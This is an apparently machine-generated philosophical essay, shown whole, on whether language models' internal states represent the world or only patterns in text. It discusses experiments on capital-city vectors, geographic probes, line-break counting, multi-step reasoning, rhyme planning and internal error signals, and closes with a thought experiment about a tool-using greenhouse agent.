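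Such a structure may need only a few fixed points to become useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed language models some colour words paired with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. The largest model, GPT-3, then gave good codes for colour words that weren't among the examples. We would expect this if the model already had the colours in roughly the right arrangement, though it may also have read web pages that list the codes.

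### A match at second hand

The octopus illustrates Iwan Williams's warning that one match can be a by-product of another. Its ring matches the coast only because it matches the messages, which happen to follow the coast. Checks with shuffled labels can't detect this by-product, because it isn't the kind of accident that Newman's objection relies on.

The match to the world and the match to text diverge when people's messages stop following the layout of the world. Suppose the castaway starts rinsing salvage from the wreck at the spring, and so mentions the wreck and the spring together in 30 messages instead of 10. In the octopus's arrangement, the spring is now about 14 units from the wreck and still about 32 from the beach, although the wreck is on the far side of the island. The arrangement has become a worse map of the coast, but it may predict her messages better than before.

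Williams therefore applies Shea's two tests for exploited resemblance. The first is whether processing is sensitive to the structure's internal relations, and the second is whether success depends on the resemblance. The same structure could pass the first test and fail the second.

### A vector that turns countries into capitals

His evidence for sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model, one example of a country and its capital, France and Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the network's activity into a prediction of the next word, as if the network had stopped there. In the middle layers, the top prediction was "Poland". At layer 19 it switched abruptly to "Warsaw", because one part of that layer had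 added a particular vector (a list of numbers) to the activity.

Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and inserted it while the network was processing unrelated text. One input repeated the nonsense phrase "table mug free China", which led the network to predict "China". With the vector inserted, it predicted "Beijing".

A toy network with two units shows why this could involve a resemblance. Suppose its state is (2, 1) for Poland, (2, 4) for Warsaw, (5, 1) for China and (5, 4) for Beijing. Adding (0, 3) to the state for each country gives the state for its capital, so an offset between the network's states matches the relation between countries and capitals. The network also treats this offset in the same way for every country, as Shea requires.

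In the real network, it worked only some of the time. Merullo and colleagues ran the same test with vectors for two other tasks.

| Task | Example | Right answer became the top prediction | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | China → Beijing | 21.3% | About 37% |
| Adding a capital letter | silver → Silver | 53.5% | About 4% |
| Forming the past tense | abolish → abolished | 7.8% | About 19% |

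Even when the right city didn't rank first, the vector usually raised its rank, on average from about tenth to about third. Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures involved countries the training text rarely mentions. In one case the network gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

The experiment shows only that a fixed vector has the right effect in many contexts. Williams speculates that the network measures the offset from France to Paris and applies it to Poland, which would be a clear use of a relation between states. But the network might have stored the vector during training without comparing any two points.

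The capital-letter task shows how little can be inferred from the mechanism about what it represents. "Silver" and "silver" differ only as strings of characters, yet the network gets from one to the other in the same way as it gets from a country to its capital, and more reliably. Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and "Warsaw" is also the word people usually write when they name that capital, so the network's step from Poland to "Warsaw" could reflect either fact.

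### Moving cities on the internal map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model answers better when its internal states match geography more closely. They studied DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion weights. Using similarity analysis, they found only a weak match between countries' real positions and the network's activity, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.2. Probes did better at recovering a city's latitude and longitude from the activity. Non-linear probes consistently beat linear ones, which hardly happened in Gurnee and Tegmark's study.

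Chen and colleagues then used the probes to edit the networks' activity. Suppose a probe places Tokyo 300 km from its true position. A small change to the network's activity might reduce this error to 200 km, and the opposite change might increase it to 400 km. After each edit, they tested whether the network still named the right country for the city. Williams reports that edits away from the true position made the networks much less accurate, and edits towards it made them slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest the gain was small because the networks were already doing about as well as they could.

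This comes close to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's distortion test, because it varies the match and measures success. The damage alone would be weak evidence, since almost any disturbance can make a network perform worse, but the improvement is stronger evidence.

Williams has two reservations. Chen and colleagues scored answers against the facts, but he thinks the right measure of success is how probable an answer is as text, because both networks had learned only to predict text. His second reservation is that they varied only the match with geography. Moving Tokyo's representation towards its true coordinates may also move it towards the representations of cities that people mention alongside Tokyo, so a better match with text could explain the better answers.

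A network also needs little of a map to answer the question they asked. It can name Tokyo's country without representing how far Tokyo is from Osaka. An edit that moves Tokyo away from its true position may simply make the network's activity for Tokyo less like its activity for other Japanese cities. That would worsen the answers even of a network that sorted cities by country and represented no distances.

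### If Kraków became the capital

Williams uses an imaginary case to show why the measure of success matters. Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital.

| What the model's task is | Answering "Warsaw" before the move | Answering "Warsaw" after the move |
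|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital | Succeeds | Fails |
| Predicting what people write | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The model's internal states are the same throughout. If its task is to name the capital, it fails because the relation inside the model no longer matches the relation between Poland and its capital. If its task is to predict what people write, it succeeds because that internal relation still matches people's habits.

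Suppose that after the move, 95% of new sentences naming Poland's capital say Warsaw and 5% say Kraków. A model that gives the two words these probabilities has an average training penalty of about 0.20 at that point in the sentence. A model that somehow learned of the move and reversed the probabilities would have an accurate map, but it would be much worse at predicting text, with an average penalty of about 2.85.

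### Where a model gets its tasks

An observer can describe the model's task either way, but Williams doesn't think the choice is arbitrary. Following Shea, he looks at which outcomes stabilised the system's behaviour, which for a language model means looking at its training.

Language models first learn to predict the next token, in a stage called pre-training. If a sentence in the training text names the wrong capital for a country, pre-training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Truth affects what the model learns only by affecting what people wrote. Williams concludes that a model with no other training has the task of producing probable text.

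Developers often train a language model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further changes to the language model. The developers may ask reviewers to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. If reviewers prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital of Australia, that fact about Australia is part of why the model now answers as it does.

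Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that feedback of this kind can give a model tasks that concern the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. They argue that the information can reach the model indirectly, just as most people can think about enriched uranium though they know of it only from what others say or write. Williams is more doubtful about this part of their account, because people so often write about absent, past or fictional things that a word is a poor sign of the thing it names.

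Human feedback can also reward false answers. In the Kraków case, reviewers who had missed the news would reward "Warsaw". A sceptic could say that training selects for answers people approve of, and that truth matters only when it wins approval. One reply is that reviewers who check an atlas approve of answers largely because they are true, so the facts still explain which dispositions survive. An occasional mistaken reward doesn't change this, just as a frog's occasional snap at a pebble doesn't change what its tongue is for. The reply is much weaker on subjects where reviewers can't check the answer and may prefer one that sounds confident. A model could therefore have world-directed tasks in some subjects but not others.

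Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, if what a model's states are about depends on its history, two identical models can differ in what their states are about. Suppose an untrained network's random weights happened to match those of a trained model. The two would give the same answers, but the untrained network's states would be about nothing. Similarly, a round of human feedback might change what a model's internal map of capitals is about while leaving the map exactly as it was. This seems less strange given that delivery robots with identical internal values could also have different targets if their tasks differed.

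### What text prediction could select for by itself

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. They point out that the same fact can be put into words in many ways. With 100 countries and 50 ways of stating a capital, there are 5,000 possible sentences. A network could memorise them all, or it could store 100 country-capital pairs and 50 phrasings. A network with limited capacity will tend towards the second solution because it needs less storage, so training favours states that track what the sentences have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this to be the state of the world that the sentences describe.

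Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is the Othello network. They argue that its internal states came to track the board because doing so helped to predict legal moves, and that tracking the board is therefore their function. They grant that games are unusual, since strict rules determine which moves are legal and nothing so strict governs ordinary writing. In a later blog post, they describe this part of their argument as more tentative than the part about fine-tuning.

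Williams allows that resemblance to the world might help even a model whose only task is to produce probable text. Suppose the model has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might first retrieve a country's real capital and then change its answer to a likely mistake. Or it might use patterns in text to go straight from the passage to the mistake. So for Williams, the fact that the task is textual doesn't show which resemblance the network uses.

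The argument from economy supports a world-directed reading less than it seems to. The 100 stored pairs could link countries with their capitals, or the names of countries with the words people write for their capitals. Both lists are equally short, and after the quiet move to Kraków the list of words would predict text better. In Othello, the text and the world can't diverge in this way, because every game in the training data follows the rules. Othello therefore shows that prediction can produce an internal representation of the board, but it is weak evidence about what prediction selects for when writers are out of date, mistaken or making things up.

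### An experiment with Canberra and Sydney

Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a network uses its match with the world or its match with text. Researchers would take a layer whose states correspond both to facts about capitals and to a pattern in text, and edit its geometry in two ways. One edit would make it match the facts more closely, and the other the text. If the network relies on the layer's match with the facts, the first edit should improve its performance more than the second.

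Telling the two kinds of resemblance apart requires cases where the facts and the text differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, Abuja. One edit would move the model's state for Australia closer to its state for Canberra, and another would move it closer to its state for Sydney. For a model with only pre-training, researchers would measure how much probability it gives to the words people write. For a model also trained with human feedback, they would measure whether its answers are true. The same edits might therefore lead to different conclusions about the two models.

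The result would also depend on which textual pattern the researchers chose as the rival. "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" more often overall, but after the words "the capital of Australia is", people mostly write "Canberra". The edit towards Canberra would help a network that tracked this narrower pattern, even if its states were only about text. A fair test needs the strongest textual rival, but for well-known facts that rival hardly differs from the facts.

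Popular misconceptions might make better test cases, because most of what people write about them is false. But a model with only pre-training usually predicts such text well by repeating the misconception. Researchers would have to find passages where the probable continuation depends on the truth even though few writers state it, such as measurements reported by people who don't know what they imply. If bringing a layer closer to the truth then improved prediction more than bringing it closer to any pattern in what people say about the subject, the textual explanation would be hard to defend.

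Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. In the *Mind & Language* version of his article, Williams calls it a live possibility that text-based models represent the world, but says that showing this requires ruling out more deflationary contents.

### A map of a line of text

One well-studied structure in a language model almost certainly has text as its target. In text with a fixed line width, a new line starts whenever the next word won't fit. A model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks, but its input tokens don't show how many characters they contain or how wide the line is.

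In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens so far and represents the total as a position along a curved line in its activation space. Groups of features mark out stretches of this curve, much as place cells mark out stretches of a corridor. Other parts of the network then twist the curve to estimate how far the current position is from the edge.

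Suppose lines can hold 40 characters, the current line has 35, and the next word is "tiger". With the space before it, the word needs six characters and only five are left, so the model should start a new line. If the model's count were one character too low, it would put "tiger" on the current line.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account by intervening on the network. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions. This is better evidence of an exploited resemblance than anyone has for the map of cities. The internal positions match the number of characters, later processing uses them, and accurate line breaks depend on the match. The illusions also provide a kind of misrepresentation, because the line has a definite number of characters and the model gets that number wrong.

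So a model confined to text can have something like a map. The number of characters on a line is also a hidden cause of the input, since it influences where line breaks occur but isn't given in any token. A sceptic about world-directed content can accept all of this, because the hidden cause is a feature of the text itself, but can no longer say that such models only register which words tend to follow which.

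### What each side can still say

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein defend internal representation in language models using informational, causal and structural theories of representation, as well as teleosemantic ones, which explain content by biological or learned function. This strategy is strong because a critic can't escape it by rejecting a single theory. However, passing several tests for representation doesn't by itself determine what a state represents. A state that carries information about Warsaw also carries information about the word "Warsaw", and a structure that resembles one will often resemble the other.

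On the other side, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* starts from the ambiguity of language. If someone writes "meet me at the bank", her intention settles whether "bank" means a riverbank or a building with a cash machine. The article argues that words in general need such intentions to have a determinate meaning, and that language models lack the required attitudes because they have learned only from text. If this is right, a model's answer about Warsaw means something only to its readers.

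This argument is stronger against the claim that models say things than against the claim that their internal structures have content. A rat's place cells don't express intentions either, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, who start from internal states, explicitly leave open whether models understand language or have minds. The claim that text gives a model no information about things is also hard to maintain without qualification, since a probe can recover the approximate position of a city that wasn't in the probe's training data.

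Sceptics can give a simpler argument that models represent only pieces of writing. A basic model receives and produces only text, and it succeeds in pre-training by matching text. A textual target therefore explains what the model does right, and in the Kraków case it also explains why the model isn't penalised for being out of date. Anyone who claims that the world is also a target should be able to point to something the textual target leaves unexplained. Human feedback may provide this for some models. For pre-training alone, the burden of proof seems to be on the person making that claim, at least outside domains like board games.

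Some sceptics go further and object to any attempt to explain how a model's states connect with things. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that language can produce only concepts about grounding, never grounding itself, so every specification of the relation is just another description. That is true, but it isn't evidence against the relation being described. A textbook can accurately describe how stomachs digest food without digesting any itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that the connection lies in a model's training. They may be wrong about that, but their account doesn't have to create the connection it describes.

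Giving a model a camera wouldn't automatically settle whether it represents the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model that takes in images might represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training selected states for tracking what the images show. The same question would arise for the octopus if it could see the island through a periscope, and it does arise for a brain that receives only the activity of its own senses.

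The choice between the world and text may also be too coarse. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents could be partly alien, because its training history is so unlike ours. A state might track something like what a well-informed writer would write next, which depends on the facts, on what people know and on what they bother to mention. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków, such a state would track the change once well-informed writers learned of it, some time before most writers caught up.

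## Offline use and self-detected error in text-trained models

For Gładziejewski, a representation must resemble its target, guide action, work in the target's absence and let its system detect errors. Whether a language model meets these conditions depends on what its developers have done with it. Besides pre-trained predictors and chatbots tuned on human feedback, there are now agents that can send commands to other programs, for instance to search the web, run code or control a device, and receive the results as new input. Many current systems take in images or use such tools, so they are no longer confined to text. A verdict on the pre-trained predictor may therefore not apply to the systems most people use.

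### Is writing a kind of action?

Gładziejewski uses "action" to mean active inference and deliberately leaves desires and intentions out of the definition, so a language model can't fail this condition merely because it has no desires. Goldstein and Levinstein ask a more demanding question, whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation for them is that it pursues goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive.

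When a predictor writes the token it predicts, its prediction is guaranteed to succeed, because that token becomes its next input. Unlike someone running from a tiger, who may not reach safety, a predictor that writes "Warsaw" will find "Warsaw" in its input wherever Poland's capital is. Its average surprise at its own words would stay the same if the government moved to Kraków and the model received no evidence of the move, so a match between the model and Poland can't explain the success. During pre-training the predictor doesn't even act in this way, because the next token comes from an existing text whatever it predicts.

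Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model that learned to predict tokens can do nothing else. They are right that a predictor may acquire other abilities, such as translation, but an ability to translate isn't yet an action with a target outside the text.

A chatbot's words affect a reader, and its training favoured some words over others because of reviewers' reactions. Gładziejewski says that maps also guide "cognitive actions", such as judging the distance between two districts, and a chatbot does something similar when it answers a question about distances. Where reviewers could check the facts, its training also rewarded true answers, so a match with the world can help explain its success.

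An agent's commands can succeed or fail without anyone reading them. Suppose an agent has to warm a greenhouse from 14 °C to 20 °C by opening a heating valve. It estimates that each turn adds 2 °C, so it opens the valve three turns. Whether the temperature reaches 20 °C depends on the valve and the greenhouse.

Connecting the output to a valve isn't enough to make the network's internal states about valves. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe SHRDLU, a 1968 program that moved virtual blocks in response to typed instructions. Its programmers decided which symbols stood for which blocks and movements. In the same way, engineers decide which line of text opens the valve, and the network would write the same line with the cable unplugged. Training can provide a closer connection, because developers often train agents on whether they complete their tasks, and the outcomes of earlier commands then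 help explain the agent's present choices. If an agent received its tools only after training, someone defending the claim that its states are about valves would have to rely on its designers' purposes, which Shea accepts as a substitute for a history of such outcomes.

Some of an agent's targets are text. If the agent has to correct a spelling mistake in a file, the file is outside the network but contains only characters. A heater that the agent controls is a clearer example of a target that isn't text.

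### Absent from the world or absent from the prompt

A text-bound model has no current causal contact with Texas, so on Facchin's definition it is always strongly decoupled from Texas. The same is true of a teaspoon in Warsaw. The condition was meant to identify a system's ability to keep using a structure when its target isn't controlling it, but a system that never has contact with its target meets the condition without doing anything.

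A better test for such a model is whether it computes with something that its prompt doesn't mention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features influenced one another. They then checked the main steps by changing activity in the original network.

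One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". Features for Texas became active, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the Texas step was only part of how it reached the answer.

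Another prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt didn't name it, and Haiku suggested visual disturbances. With those features suppressed, it instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disorders, which it had also represented.

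Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features active and led Haiku to continue with something other than a capital. This counts against the sceptical view that "Dallas" simply sets off one receptor, which sets off the next to produce "Austin". The network combines the Texas features with the kind of answer requested, which is closer to consulting a map. It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

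### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme before it writes the line. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", it ended the second with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied.

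Decoding a coming rhyme from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a location as causally active only if replacing its state with the one from a poem with another rhyme substantially shifts the ending towards that other rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also requires the same state to help produce both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". The paper reports that some models have features that do both, and that removing these features changes the output.

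Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the Plan?* that pre-trained predictors can do this too. They tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They averaged the difference in a network's activity between first lines with two different rhymes, then added a multiple of that average at a single position in a new poem. One model completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the change and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes normally did.

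To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked each model for a new ending. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The effects were generally stronger in tuned models than in pre-trained ones.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less preparation in the Qwen-3 models. In those with 8 to 14 billion weights, activating a different rhyme changed both the ending and the words before it. But while the researchers kept the new rhyme active, the model was just as likely to reach it from the original words as from the new ones. The two results may be compatible, because the words in a line can point to a rhyme even when the model would reach it without them. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* concludes that models often identify a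 rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's objection to replay in rats applies here too. Activity for "rabbit" at the line break might just be the beginning of writing "rabbit". This objection is harder to defend when the same activity also changes the words leading up to the rhyme. But a planned rhyme is itself text, so this evidence shows only that a model can work with text it hasn't written yet. The Dallas and preeclampsia cases are better candidates for decoupling from something in the world, provided the model's states in those cases are about places and illnesses rather than words.

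The condition isn't trivial for an agent with a thermometer, because the agent can lose its contact with the greenhouse. Between readings, it has to work from its own estimate of what the valve does. In this respect, it is like the walker with satellite navigation. The experiments on capitals, diagnoses and rhymes support this conclusion only indirectly, because none of them involved tools.

### Errors in training and errors in use

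The training loss is the most obvious error signal in a language model, but only the training procedure uses it, and the network never receives it as input. If we count the network and this procedure as one system, that system detects its errors and corrects its map, although the errors may concern only text. Once developers freeze the weights for release, the network keeps these corrections, but the procedure no longer detects or corrects errors.

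A frozen network can still respond to surprising input. If a text includes the claim that Kraków is now Poland's capital, the network will probably give "Kraków" a higher probability later in that text. The claim changes the network's activity, which Goldstein and Levinstein call its temporary state, but not its weights. In Gładziejewski's terms, this change resembles correcting one's position more than correcting the map. In a new text without the claim, the network will favour "Warsaw" again.

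Even within one text, a better prediction doesn't prove that the network detected an error. A standard transformer receives each new token in full and has no built-in mechanism for subtracting its prediction from that token. It might learn to compare the two, but it could also use the new evidence without recording that its earlier prediction was wrong.

A chatbot's apology isn't good evidence that it detected an error, because its training may have taught it to apologise whenever a user objects. Models can also describe their own processing wrongly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but the network had combined an approximate total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

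### Internal signs of a wrong answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a network's activity can reveal mistakes that the model goes on to make anyway. They tested two pre-trained models and two tuned ones on ten sets of questions, marked the answers, and trained linear probes on the models' activity to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked best on activity at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

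The table compares three ways of detecting errors in one tuned model, Mistral-7b-instruct. Each score is the probability that the method rates a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | General knowledge | Resolving pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the network's activity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Model's lowest score for any token of the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
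| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

So the model's activity contained information about its errors that it largely failed to report and made little use of when answering. Orgad and colleagues generated 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. A probe that measured only how hard a question was couldn't have done this, because all 30 answers were to the same question. They suggest that mechanisms favouring likely words may override mechanisms favouring true ones. They also mention later work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) that defines this "hidden knowledge" and studies its extent.

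The researchers used a probe to detect errors that the model itself didn't detect, much as a blood test can reveal an infection that the patient hasn't noticed. The probes also depended on labels that the model never had. When probes trained on one kind of question were tested on another, they rarely detected errors better than the model's own output scores did, unless the two kinds required similar skills. The network may therefore have no general sign of error to use.

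Haiku does use one internal signal, but it concerns missing knowledge rather than a mistake already made. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it in an ordinary chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definite record of him. They found features for "can't answer" that are active by default in such chats. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress these default features, so Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport apparently at random.

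Haiku seems to have learned to act on this signal during tuning. Without the chat format, the same network continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Removing the format only approximates a pre-trained predictor, since the network had still been tuned.

The signal is also unreliable. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were active, presumably because his name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. But many of these experiments required changing features by much more than their normal level of activity. Lindsey and colleagues also think they have found only part of the mechanism.

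### An agent that reads a thermometer

The agent opens the greenhouse valve by three turns and expects 20 °C. If each turn adds only 1 °C, the thermometer shows 17 °C. This case comes closer to meeting Bickhard's requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors, because the mismatch comes from the greenhouse and the agent can respond to it.

How the agent responds to the reading matters more than the reading itself. Suppose the agent keeps its estimate of 2 °C per turn. It opens the valve by another 1.5 turns and reaches 18.5 °C, then by another 0.75 turns and reaches 19.25 °C. It keeps getting closer to 20 °C even though its estimate is still wrong. If the agent instead revises its estimate to 1 °C per turn after the first reading, it has corrected something like its map, and it can bring the greenhouse to 20 °C in a single adjustment of three more turns.

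This correction may not last. If the agent keeps the new estimate only in its current text, it will open the valve three turns again in the next session. Saving a note and reading it later would correct the combined system of network and notes but leave the weights unchanged. Developers could also train the network further on the record of the failure.

Other tools report failures in words. If an agent tries to open a file and is told that no such file exists, it may be mistaken about its position, because it is looking in the wrong folder, or its map may be wrong, because the file never existed. Listing the folder's contents would help it tell which, whereas repeating the same command would make no use of the signal. Some failures produce no signal. If the agent copies an old version of the right file, the computer may report success. A broken thermometer that always shows 20 °C would mislead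 the agent in the same way, so the agent's access to the world still depends on its input.

The table applies the three conditions to each system, assuming that its internal structure resembles the relevant target.

| Condition | Pre-trained predictor | Chatbot tuned on human feedback | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides action | Only trivially, since its output becomes its input | Partly, on subjects where reviewers could check answers | Yes, when success depends on things outside the system |
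| Works without its target | Trivially for the world; some evidence for text not yet written | Trivially for the world; good evidence for facts the prompt leaves out | Probably, and not trivially, but the evidence is indirect |
| Detects its own errors | Not shown once the weights are frozen | Partly; it can act on signs of ignorance but leaves many signs of error unused | Yes, when results reveal a failure and the agent changes course; corrections may last only one session |
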